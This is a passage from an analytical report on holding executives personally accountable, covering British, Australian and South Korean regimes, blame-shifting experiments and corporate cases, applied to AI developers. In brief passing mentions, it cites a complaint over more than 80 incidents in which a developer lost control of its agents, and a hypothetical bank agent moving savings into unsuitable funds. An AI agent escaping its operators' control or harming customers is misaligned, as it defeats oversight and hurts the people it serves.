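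The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October and consists of examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability as one of the guidance's three main subjects, and reports that firms had struggled to work out how the old rules apply to new uses of AI. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP said the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, even when an agent does the work.

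If a bank's AI agent moves customers' savings into unsuitable funds, a senior manager can't blame the software. The head of operations, who is responsible for the bank's technology, would be an obvious person to question, along with whoever runs the savings business. It is less clear what would count as reasonable steps. She might have to test the agent on past cases, limit how much money it can move and check a sample of its decisions, but no published case settles whether that is enough. Although British bankers have had statements of responsibilities for a decade, their lawyers still can't say exactly what the reasonable-steps test requires for AI.

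These rules cover banks that use AI but don't cover the companies that build it. The Treasury is considering whether to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would let financial regulators set standards for the services those providers supply to banks. Designation wouldn't make the providers' executives senior managers under the regime.

### Australia's bankers

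Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime for large banks in July 2018 and for the rest a year later. Like the British regime, it made banks register their top executives, give each a written statement of accountability and map how their responsibilities fit together. Executives had to take reasonable steps to prevent serious damage to the bank. If they failed, they could lose bonuses that the bank had to hold back for several years, and the regulator could disqualify them but not fine them.

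*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) examines whether accountability makes executives manage risks more diligently, and whether this in turn improves the bank's *risk culture*, meaning how its staff habitually deal with risk. The study used a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organisations. The interviewees were accountable executives and people who reported to them.

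Researchers found that executives under personal accountability rules felt more accountable and thought more slowly and deliberately about their decisions. Sheedy's *Before the horse has bolted* adds that they took more interest in risk management and that their staff copied them. The researchers also found that clear responsibility helped decisions get made and problems get solved (Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR*). Critics of personal liability usually fear the opposite, but an executive who knows a decision is hers can make it without waiting for other departments.

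However, the interviewees may describe themselves as more diligent than they are. Sheedy describes them as executives in risk, compliance and assurance, who see a lot of what goes on in a bank but also become more important under a regime that makes risk management more important. The regime also covered every Australian bank by July 2019, so there were no similar Australian banks outside it for comparison.

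The timing makes the results even harder to interpret. The regime followed scandals over bad advice and fees for services that customers never received (Canestrari-Soh, 2021, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*). During the regime's first months, a royal commission was questioning bank executives in televised hearings, and the chief executive and chairman of National Australia Bank resigned after the commission's final report. These events would probably have made bankers nervous even without the new law.

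A later survey by the banking regulator, APRA, suggests that even where responsibilities were clear at the top of a bank, they weren't always clear to other staff. It covered 18 institutions and about 165,000 employees (Mallesons' *Bank risk culture misalignment between perceptions and actual risk management capability*). In some banks, only about two-thirds of executives believed that people in their business were clear about their risk responsibilities, and only about half of respondents understood how the business, the risk department and internal audit divide the work, according to Guerdon Associates' *APRA*. The Code of Practice gives AI developers a similar division of responsibilities, but their engineers may not know about it even if the safety framework describes it.

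The Financial Accountability Regime, which has much the same design, replaced the banking rules in March 2024 and took in insurers and pension funds a year later. The government at one point proposed fining executives directly for failing in their duties, but the final law left this out, so Australia still relies mainly on lost bonuses and disqualification. The regime is too new to have produced much evidence of its own.

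### South Korea's company heads

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is much harsher. It followed public anger over fatal accidents for which owners and builders received little or no punishment, in some cases because the dead worked for subcontractors. KLRI's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), an English translation of the statute, states that the law's purpose is to prevent accidents by punishing companies, their owners and "responsible managing officers" who neglect their safety duties. If a worker dies because of that neglect, the owner or officer faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won.

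The Act took effect on 27 January 2022 (Hwang, 2024, *Initial decisions on the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*). At first it applied only to larger workplaces. Its duties are mostly organisational. The head of the company must set up a safety system, pay for it and check every six months that it works. Like the Code of Practice, the Act regulates how a company manages risk, but Korean prosecutors can use its criminal penalties only after somebody has died or been seriously hurt.

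South Korean courts have convicted nearly everyone they have tried under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* counted 22 first-instance rulings up to August 2024, all of them convictions. Only three chief executives received prison terms that were not suspended. According to the law firm Daeryun, one of the earliest cases involved a subcontractor's worker who died after hitting a heat shield at a steel plant. The steelmaker's representative director was sentenced to a year in prison, and the Supreme Court made his conviction final. The heaviest sentence a trial court had imposed by the end of 2025 was 15 years. It went to the head of the battery maker Aricell, where a fire killed 23 workers, and he appealed.

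The defendants mostly ran small companies. Asia Business Daily later counted 31 rulings, of which 27 concerned firms with 50 to 299 employees, four concerned firms with 300 to 999, and none concerned a larger firm. The head of a small builder often decides personally whether to buy scaffolding, so prosecutors can easily connect him to the accident. At a large company, many managers stand between the chief executive and the building site, and the company can afford good lawyers. British competition bans also fall mostly on directors of small firms. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have thousands of employees.

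Large Korean companies have also appointed chief safety officers, and lawyers disagree about whether this protects the chief executive. The Act defines the responsible officer as the person in overall charge of the business "or" someone with equivalent responsibility for safety. Employers would like this to mean that the safety officer can be liable instead of the chief executive. The labour ministry says the appointment alone doesn't release the chief executive. Liability depends on who has the final say over safety staff and budgets. There have been few rulings on large companies, so the courts haven't had much chance to settle the dispute. An AI law with similar wording would encourage developers to appoint a head of safety who risked prison without having the power to delay a launch.

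### Did fewer Korean workers die?

Jeong (2026), a lawyer, reports 623 deaths from employers' safety violations in 2022, 597 in 2023 and 589 in 2024, and calls the decline minimal. The fall of 34 from 2022 to 2024 may be due to chance. If fatal accidents happen independently, a yearly total of about 600 typically varies by chance by roughly 25 (the square root of 600), and the difference between two such totals by roughly 35.

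The labour ministry's figures are slightly higher for the early years. They also cover the year before the Act and separate larger workplaces from smaller ones, which the Act didn't cover until January 2024. The Act still exempts firms with fewer than five employees.

| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces (under the Act from January 2022) | Deaths at smaller workplaces (mostly under the Act from January 2024) | Total |
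|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | 683 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 |

*Larger workplaces have at least 50 employees or, in construction, a project worth at least 5 billion won.*

Total deaths fell by 94 between 2021 and 2024, too large a drop to be due to chance. But the whole drop was at smaller workplaces, and most of it came before the Act applied to them. Deaths barely changed at larger workplaces, where chief executives had risked prison since 2022. This is the closest thing to a comparison group in any of the three countries, and it doesn't suggest that the Act reduced deaths.

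The comparison is imperfect because construction slumped in 2023 and 2024, which may have emptied small sites faster than large ones, and because the government was also promoting risk assessments at workplaces of all sizes. The numbers are also small enough that chance could hide a real fall of a tenth at larger workplaces. Still, if the Act had frightened chief executives into transforming safety, the effect should have been more visible. According to Daeryun, 33 people died at the 20 largest builders in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, while deaths and injuries together rose by 12.1% over that period, from 1,666 to 1,868. Better reporting might explain some of the extra injuries, but it is unlikely to explain the deaths.

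The weak results have several possible explanations. Prison may not be a credible threat when most sentences are suspended and no court has convicted the head of a very large firm. Chief executives may have responded with paperwork, since they can defend themselves by showing that they had a safety system. Or they may have tried hard and found that a head office can't do much to stop a worker from stepping under a crane. Jeong writes that the Supreme Court's sentencing commission has begun to prepare guidelines for these cases. If sentences become tougher and deaths still don't fall, weak punishment will seem a less likely explanation.

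### Do good candidates refuse the job?

In the PRA's survey, 83% of British firms said the regime hadn't made any senior post hard to fill. The exceptions are more worrying for AI, because the posts firms named included head of operations and chief risk officer, which have very broad duties. A few firms also saw fewer candidates for non-executive directorships. Some found it hard to recruit technology specialists from outside finance, though high demand for those skills may explain that difficulty equally well.

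In the government's 2025 consultation, several firms reported that the accountability rules deter candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. They also blamed slow approvals and rules that delay bonuses. These firms were asking for lighter regulation, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but it is plausible because an American risk manager can work in New York without facing such rules. If only one country made AI executives personally liable, its developers would probably have similar difficulty recruiting from abroad, or would keep their senior staff elsewhere.

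Some people told the PRA that firms might replace a departing manager with someone from a similar background to get through the approval process, but the PRA had no data to confirm or reject this. The same incentive could lead an AI developer to choose a compliance officer over a researcher who understands the model but has never dealt with a regulator.

The evidence of caution is stronger. Half of the British firms said that the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some traced this partly to uncertainty about what they had to document. Caution of that kind is wasteful, because keeping more records doesn't by itself make a bank safer. But the survey results don't show how much of the caution was of this kind and how much was the kind that Parliament wanted, such as turning down reckless loans. Most firms thought that decisions were still made at the right level, and only a few reported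 that staff were passing too many of them upwards.

The PRA found that managers' early nervousness faded as they got used to the regime. They could learn what was normal from colleagues and supervisors. AI executives would have less to learn from at first, so a new law might frighten them more than the British one frightened bankers, at least for a few years.

### Why AI is harder than banking

| Regime | Paperwork | Behaviour | Harm | What else was changing |
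|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Clearer responsibilities and better handovers | Better, according to managers; some support from employees | Not measured | Capital rules, bank restructuring, pay rules |
| Australia | Accountability statements and maps | More diligence, according to interviews | Not measured | Royal commission and public scandals |
| South Korea | Safety systems and new safety officers | Little direct evidence | No clear fall in deaths where the Act applied first | Construction slump, other safety programmes |

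Unlike the AI Office, banking regulators can influence who gets a senior job without proving that anybody did anything wrong, because banks need a licence and their senior managers need approval. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but some of those firms presumably withdrew because they expected it to. An AI developer doesn't need a general licence to operate in the EU, and nobody has to approve its head of risk. Regulators would have to take action against that person after a mistake, when the case is much harder to make and the model is already in use.

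Bankers also know roughly what good practice looks like. Rules on capital, lending and record-keeping have built up over decades, and auditors check whether banks follow them. When a regulator accuses a manager of failing to take reasonable steps, both sides can point to what other banks do. An AI developer may be testing for an ability that no earlier model had, using a method invented last year. A regulator therefore has much less to compare the developer's work with.

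Financial firms have failures that can be counted every month, such as customer complaints, payment outages and bad loans, so a regulator can tell fairly soon whether a manager's controls work. South Korea has hundreds of workplace deaths a year, and even that is barely enough to tell whether its law holding executives liable reduces them. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once in twenty years or never, so a country could punish executives for decades without learning whether the punishments made a catastrophe less likely.

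Regulators would therefore have to count smaller failures. California's complaint against OpenAI refers to more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents, so there may already be enough incidents to compare developers or follow one developer over time. But most such incidents become known only if the company looks for them and reports what it finds. If reported incidents rise after a law makes executives liable, it could be because the models are becoming more dangerous or because executives have started looking for incidents.

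## Do named duties push blame onto middle managers?

Large South Korean companies have appointed safety officers whom a court might punish in place of the chief executive. An AI developer could shift blame further down, to the manager who ran one set of tests. *Scapegoating* means blaming someone while others who had more power over the failure escape blame. A manager who signs a false test report deserves some punishment, but he is still a scapegoat if the executive who gave him four days for a three-week test goes unpunished.

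### How a duty moves down a company

The worry arises because Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a "cascading responsibility structure". In the power-grid example, the head of research might make her cybersecurity manager responsible for the test, and he might hand it to a team leader, who would run it and sign the results.

Each signature on the way back up the chain covers something vaguer than the one below it. The team leader signs that the model failed 48 of 50 attack tasks, the manager signs that the tests were adequate, and the head of research signs that her managers followed the process. If the model later helps somebody black out a city, the team leader's statement is the easiest to disprove because it is the most specific, while the head of research's may still be true. The chief executive, who chose a launch date that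 left four days for testing, may not have signed anything about safety.

The company's records will probably be uneven in the same way. Measure 10.1 of the Code commits signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results, and to track "key decisions" in managing systemic risk. An evaluation has a date, a result and usually an author. But if a chief executive chooses a December launch for commercial reasons, nobody may think of it as a decision about risk, so the company may not record it as one. An investigator looking for a document that ties a person to an act will therefore find one sooner at the lower levels of the company.

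American accounting has had a similar chain of signatures for more than twenty years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its reports. A finance chief can't personally check the books of forty subsidiaries, so she often asks the people who run them to certify their own part first. The Act doesn't require this practice, called *sub-certification*, and companies use it largely to protect the officers who do have to sign.

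Sub-certification can prevent mistakes, because a divisional accountant who has to sign may look harder at a doubtful sale and can refuse to sign until somebody corrects it. But the top officers certify much of the report based on what they know, so clean sub-certificates are also evidence that the officers had no reason for suspicion. If an accountant signs a false sub-certificate, the employer has grounds for dismissal and prosecutors can use the document as evidence. The Act's prison terms for false certification apply to the top officers, but the accountant can still be prosecuted under ordinary fraud laws.

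In an early test of the Act, prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, over a huge accounting fraud. All five of the company's former finance chiefs, who had ranked just below him, pleaded guilty, while Scrushy said that his subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005 despite his signature on the certificates, although a judge in a later civil case ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

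### An experiment on delegated blame

Blame may move down a company because the documents exist, or because people really do hold a delegate more responsible than the person who delegated. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested the second possibility with students in Zurich. They put the students in groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, with each point worth 3 Swiss francs. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave the first and second players 9 points each and the other two, the receivers, 1 point each.

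The first player could choose either split or hand the decision to the second player, who could not refuse. One receiver, chosen at random, could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others, in any combination. Both receivers stated in advance what they would do in every situation, so the experiment recorded how people would punish choices their group never made.

| What happened | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
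|---|---|---|
| First player chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, and the second chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated, and the second chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| First player chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating let the first player avoid more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers could not.

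First players also earned more by delegating. The second players chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a first player who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.93 points. First players who chose the split themselves averaged 4.80 points with the fair one and 4.73 with the unfair one. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers continued to spare the delegators.

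However, the option to delegate barely changed how often the victims lost out. When people could punish but not delegate, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split, compared with 39% when they could do both. The threat of punishment still worked, since the figure was about 80% when people could delegate but not punish. In this game, delegation made punishment less fair but not less effective. A company might be different, because the person at the top can keep looking for a delegate who will agree.

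Two variations tested the limits of blame shifting. In one, the first player could leave the decision to a die with a 40% chance of the unfair split. When the die produced that split, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, far more than when the first player had left the choice to a person. In the other, the first player could get the unfair split only by delegating, like a chief executive who never signs a release. Receivers took fewer points from the second player than in the main game (2.85 instead of 3.96). They took slightly more from the first player (1.53 points), but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

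Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility that divides it among people in proportion to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29% for one based on how unkind the player's action was.

The measure is useful for assigning responsibility within AI companies. Suppose the chance of an under-tested launch is 20% before the chief executive acts. She gives the decision to a product manager whose bonus depends on launching by December, which raises the chance to 80%. He approves the launch, which raises it to 100%. She caused 60 points of the 80-point increase, so she bears three-quarters of the responsibility even though only he signed. If she had chosen a cautious manager and left the chance at 20%, she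 would bear none. An investigator can reach this result only by learning about the bonus, which won't appear in the test report.

In the Zurich game, the second player had a free choice and gained as much as the first. Middle managers usually gain less than their bosses from a launch and may fear for their jobs if they block it, so people who know about the pressure would probably blame them less. But receivers in the game saw every move, while a regulator may never hear about a conversation in which the boss made her wishes clear. The study also can't show whether a formal duty at the top would have stopped blame from shifting to the second player, because nobody told the receivers beforehand that the first player would answer for the result.

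Having someone else announce a decision seems to give less protection. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about the split, and the recipients punished both. An AI executive who decides on a release but has the head of safety announce it may therefore still take some of the blame.

### Whom American prosecutors charge

The best figures on real companies come from Garrett (2015). *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* covers 306 agreements, made between 2001 and 2014, in which American prosecutors settled a criminal case with a company, often a very large one, without convicting it. Prosecutors charged no individuals in 202 of the settlements, about two-thirds. In the other 104 they charged 414 people, most of them middle managers of some kind. About 30% of those charged were vice-presidents (59), finance chiefs (28), chief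 executives (26) or presidents (13).

These numbers don't prove that companies scapegoated their middle managers. A large company has one chief executive and perhaps a thousand middle managers, so most of the people involved in almost anything will be middle managers. Twenty-six chief executives across 306 companies is about one for every twelve companies, and the odds for an ordinary middle manager at those companies were far lower. Showing scapegoating would also require knowing how much power each person had over the crime, which can't be determined from rank alone.

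The most common outcome was that no individual was held responsible. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*, a later response by Garrett, gives the example of General Motors. The company concealed a defect in its cars that killed over a hundred people, and settled without charges against any employee.

Garrett takes the scapegoating worry seriously because of how prosecutors find their suspects. A company that wants a lenient settlement investigates itself, hands over emails and produces employees for interviews. The senior people who control the negotiations may therefore influence which names come up, and lower-level staff may be "thrown under the bus". In September 2015 the Justice Department stopped giving companies any credit for cooperation unless they provided all relevant facts about individual misconduct. This makes it harder for a company to protect everyone, but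 it can still tell the story in a way that suits its leaders.

Individual cases were also hard to win. Of the 414 people, 266 pleaded guilty and juries convicted another 42. Courts or prosecutors dropped the charges against 52 before trial and juries acquitted 11, so about 15% of the prosecutions failed, a much higher share than is normal for federal white-collar cases. Only 128 of the 308 people convicted went to prison. Garrett's main explanation is that it's difficult to establish what one person intended inside a complex organisation. This is the problem of many hands again, and it is worst for senior people, who are furthest from the documents.

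The figures apply only roughly to AI. They concern crimes such as fraud and bribery, many of which require intent, and they stop before most of today's AI developers existed. They also don't separate companies that had assigned a duty to a particular executive from companies that hadn't.

### Boeing and Volkswagen

Boeing's case looks most like scapegoating. Its 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had activated flight-control software called MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, he was not an engineer or a test pilot, and he flew only simulators. He advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on what training pilots would need and what their manuals should contain.

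The US Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleged that Forkner learned in November 2016 about an important change to MCAS and hid it from the FAA, which then left the software out of a key report on pilot training. Boeing's engineers had expanded MCAS to work at low speeds as well as high ones. Forkner had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers replied that he had seen a fault in the simulator, and that the engineering document his group received never mentioned the expansion. A senior engineer testified that he had told Forkner about the expansion by phone, but there was no record of the call.

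The jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022 after less than two hours. Flying reported that one juror saw the case as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Boeing had already settled its own criminal case in January 2021, in an agreement that explicitly cleared its senior management. Forkner's trial did not cover how engineers missed the flaws in MCAS, or what effect management's instruction to minimize pilot training might have had.

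Forkner was a middle manager, and he was exposed to blame because the company's information reached the regulator through him. At an AI developer, anyone who handles official inquiries, including the contacts that New York's law requires, will be in a similar position and could pass on an outdated account of a model in good faith. The regulator would then see who made the false statement, but not who had failed to update that person.

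At Volkswagen, the people who received prison sentences knew much more. The company admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had cheated emissions tests. Two years later, American courts sent an engineer, James Liang, to prison for 40 months and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, for seven years. Both had pleaded guilty. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud, according to Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025). Jens Hadler, the former head of diesel-engine development, got four and a half years. Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, got two years and seven months. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) links Hadler to the sale of more than two million affected cars and Jelden to nearly three million.

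The highest-ranking of the four, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board, received the lightest sentence, 15 months' probation. A department head got 22 months' probation. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, was due to stand trial with them, but the court separated his case because of his health. He denies responsibility, though prosecutors allege he knew about the illegal software by May 2014. In May 2025 it was unclear whether his trial would resume.

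Some of the blame at Volkswagen did reach top executives. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of its subsidiary Audi, confessed and received a suspended sentence in 2023. The engineers and development managers may also have deserved their heavier sentences, since they were closer to the fraud. Hadler and Jelden ran large technical departments, so most companies would consider them senior managers, but they sat below the board. The pattern fits scapegoating if the prosecutors are right about Winterkorn, but otherwise it may just reflect each person's part in the fraud.

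### TSB, Uber and SolarWinds

Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the British bank TSB, was a senior officer without final authority. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers, about 5.2 million people, to a new computer system. Many lost access to their accounts, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling, because he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised its main contractor, SABIS, which belonged to TSB's parent group.

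The case centred on a chain of assurances, much like sub-certification. SABIS relied on other suppliers, who confirmed with caveats that they were ready. SABIS then sent TSB a letter expressing confidence, although some tests were unfinished. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. He didn't attach the letter, and it wasn't in the board's papers. The regulator found that the confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, and that Abarca had relied on them without checking whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

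Signatures from people below Abarca didn't protect him. British rules had made him responsible, in writing, for the contractor, so the regulator could punish him for trusting the letter and didn't have to look for the supplier who wrote the first over-optimistic confirmation. His fine was about one six-hundredth of the £48.65 million that the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority had jointly imposed on TSB four months earlier. He had also been instrumental in postponing an earlier launch date. The regulators announced no penalty against the chief executive, who had resigned in September 2018.

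The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the regulator faulted Abarca for the assurance he personally gave the board. It is still unclear whether a senior manager would also be liable for her subordinates' failings if she hadn't vouched for their work. This matters for AI because an executive who gives no assurance may be less likely to be sanctioned than one who does.

Joe Sullivan, the Uber security chief whom a jury convicted of hiding a data breach, was also a senior officer who answered to a more powerful one. Hackers stole data on about 57 million users and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier breach. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*, Sullivan had testified to the FTC under oath ten days before he learned of the new breach. He arranged to pay the hackers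 for their silence under contracts that falsely stated they had taken no data. He later lied about the breach to Uber's new chief executive.

Sullivan received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine in 2023. Dozens of security chiefs complained that Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and a company lawyer had made him a scapegoat, since both had heard of the breach within six hours. The judge, William Orrick, partly agreed. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* quotes him asking why prosecutors hadn't charged Kalanick, whom he called "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan." But Orrick also doubted that many of Sullivan's supporters understood the facts of the case.

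Sullivan lost his appeal (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*), and the Supreme Court declined to review his conviction in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026). If Orrick was right about Kalanick, Sullivan was both guilty and a scapegoat.

Timothy Brown, the security chief at SolarWinds, fared better because the SEC dropped its case against him and the company. The SEC had never sued the chief executive. The allegations covered the company's security statements and its disclosures after hackers breached its Orion software in 2020 (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). Brown had been a vice-president for most of the period in question and became chief information security officer only afterwards.

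The terms in the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) prevent the agency from bringing the case again. SolarWinds had supported Brown throughout and kept him in his job, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, so a company doesn't always abandon the officer whose name is on the documents. But SolarWinds had good reason to stand by him, because the SEC was suing both of them over much the same statements.

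| Person | Position | Level | Outcome | What happened higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Forkner, Boeing | Chief technical pilot | Middle manager | Acquittal | The company's settlement cleared senior management |
| Jens Hadler, Volkswagen | Head of diesel-engine development | Senior manager below the board | Four and a half years in prison | The chief executive's trial stalled |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | Chief information officer | Senior officer without final authority | Fine of £81,620 | No announced penalty for the chief executive |
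| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Chief security officer | Senior officer without final authority | Probation and a $50,000 fine | No charges against the chief executive |
| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds | Head of security | Senior officer without final authority | The SEC dropped its case | The SEC didn't sue the chief executive |

Only Forkner was clearly a middle manager. In the other cases, the person blamed was a specialist one or two levels below the chief executive who knew more about the problem than the chief executive did. At an AI developer, that person would more likely be the head of risk or the head of research than the engineer who ran the tests. These are famous cases, though, and companies often dismiss junior staff without making the news.

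### Posts designed to take the blame

The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed drug company executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984) and found that some firms had what they called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Those firms arranged their lines of responsibility so that this vice-president would take the blame if something went wrong. After a period of loyal service, he could expect a move to a safer vice-presidency.

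American drug makers were subject to the same strict rule as John Park, the supermarket president. Braithwaite's finding suggests that a threat to punish executives can itself lead a company to create a scapegoat. This works only if outsiders accept the company's account of who was in charge. Braithwaite described companies that were often clear internally about who was responsible for what, but could confuse outsiders about it when that suited them. His evidence comes from interviews more than forty years ago and can't show how common the practice was or whether any AI developer has copied it.

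A scapegoat can also emerge without anyone planning it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew on cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes.

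The idea closely fits the case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was at fault because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had chosen to have her work alone, watching a system that rarely required intervention, with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off.

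AI developers increasingly ask people to supervise agents in a similar way. A monitoring tool may send an engineer hundreds of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. If she dismisses the one that mattered, the log will record her name and the time, but not the decisions to send her so many alerts or to run the agent with weak restrictions. The staff who advised against stopping OpenAI's test in June 2026 could have been blamed in the same way if the investigation had focused on who handled the alert.

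### The case for naming people anyway

Most of this evidence comes from places where no law had assigned the duty to a top executive in advance. Boeing, Volkswagen and Uber had no equivalent of the British bankers' statements of responsibilities, yet people below the top were blamed, so naming people can't have caused it. When nobody was in charge, investigators rely on messages and test records, which usually come from junior staff.

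At General Motors, nobody was clearly responsible for fixing an ignition fault, which didn't protect lower-level staff and probably prolonged the danger. Many people and committees looked at the fault over the years, but none took charge of fixing it. An internal investigation in 2014 described the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that a problem was someone else's responsibility. The company dismissed 15 employees, some of them senior.

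Naming a top executive can also stop blame from moving down, because it fixes responsibility before anyone knows how things will turn out. Abarca could not argue that someone else was responsible for the contractor, because his own statement of responsibilities assigned that job to him. TSB's register of major risks also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services. Without those documents, the regulator might have spent years working out which manager or supplier was at fault. If an executive can name others further down, however, she can pass the blame to them.

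Written duties can also protect a subordinate. A manager whose role description calls for three weeks of testing can show that the executive gave him four days. Forkner's defence relied on this sort of evidence, since the documents his group received never mentioned the change. A middle manager with no written role and no record of his objections has much less to defend himself with. Written records only help him if he dares to put his objections in writing and can still get them after losing his job.

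Finally, some subordinates deserve punishment. Sullivan deceived a regulator, and Liang and Schmidt admitted their parts in Volkswagen's fraud. If the law punished only the person with final authority, everyone below her could follow illegal instructions without risking punishment. At Sullivan's sentencing, the prosecutor argued that a prison term would teach security chiefs to do "what the law required" and not "what the company wanted". A manager who could be punished has a good reason to refuse an illegal order, and such refusals make wrongdoing harder to hide because executives almost always need other people's help to hide it.

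Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had already led companies to disclose breaches more readily. He was arguing for a lighter sentence, so he had an interest in making that effect sound large. The security chiefs who wrote to the judge described a fear of prosecution merely for doing their jobs, and the case could have had both effects.

### What would settle the question

Testing whether named duties make scapegoating worse requires counting punished executives as well as punished middle managers. Suppose 100 similar failures led to penalties for 10 executives and 20 middle managers before a law introduced named duties, and for 10 executives and 40 middle managers afterwards. The managers' share of those penalized would have risen from 67% to 80%, even though just as many executives were penalized as before. If the number of executives had instead fallen to 5, that would suggest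 that blame had moved from them to their subordinates.

A researcher would therefore need to compare similar failures at companies with and without named duties, before and after the duties began, and identify who had the power to prevent each failure. The people who identify them should not know whom the company or the regulator punished, because they might assume that whoever was punished had been in charge. The researcher could then check whether penalties fell more or less often on the people who had that power under named duties.

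British finance offers the best opportunity to test this. The senior managers regime didn't reach most investment firms until December 2019, almost four years after it reached the banks, so a study could compare the two groups over that period. About 30% of the people in Garrett's data were vice-presidents or above. To reliably detect a rise to 45%, a study would need roughly 160 punished people in each group, many more than the regulators have fined under the regime. It would therefore have to use dismissals and pay cuts, which companies mostly keep confidential. The regulators could collect those records, but the ones from before 2016 would be patchy.

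A similar comparison between AI developers is not feasible because so few providers have systemic-risk duties that one unusual company could determine the result. The comparison would also have to separate companies that name only a few executives from those that name managers at many levels, since the two approaches may have opposite effects.

A laboratory study would be much quicker. Researchers could repeat the Zurich game and tell some groups, before anyone chooses, that the first player will answer for the result whoever makes the decision. In other groups, the second player would sign a written acceptance of responsibility. If naming the first player kept the punishment on that player, and the second player's signature shifted it to the second, that would support naming people at the top and distrusting signatures collected from subordinates. The first player should also be able to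 pressure the second in private, as can happen in a real company but could not in the original game.

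## How can a law keep responsibility with those who decide?

A statute that names the chief executive does little if he can pass the duty to a subordinate by memo. Under the workplace safety laws that nearly all Australian states share, nobody can transfer a duty to another person. Company officers must exercise "due diligence", which includes understanding the hazards of the business, making sure it has the money and processes to control them, and checking that it uses both. An officer may hire experts to do the work, but if the work fails, a court looks at whether she exercised due diligence herself.

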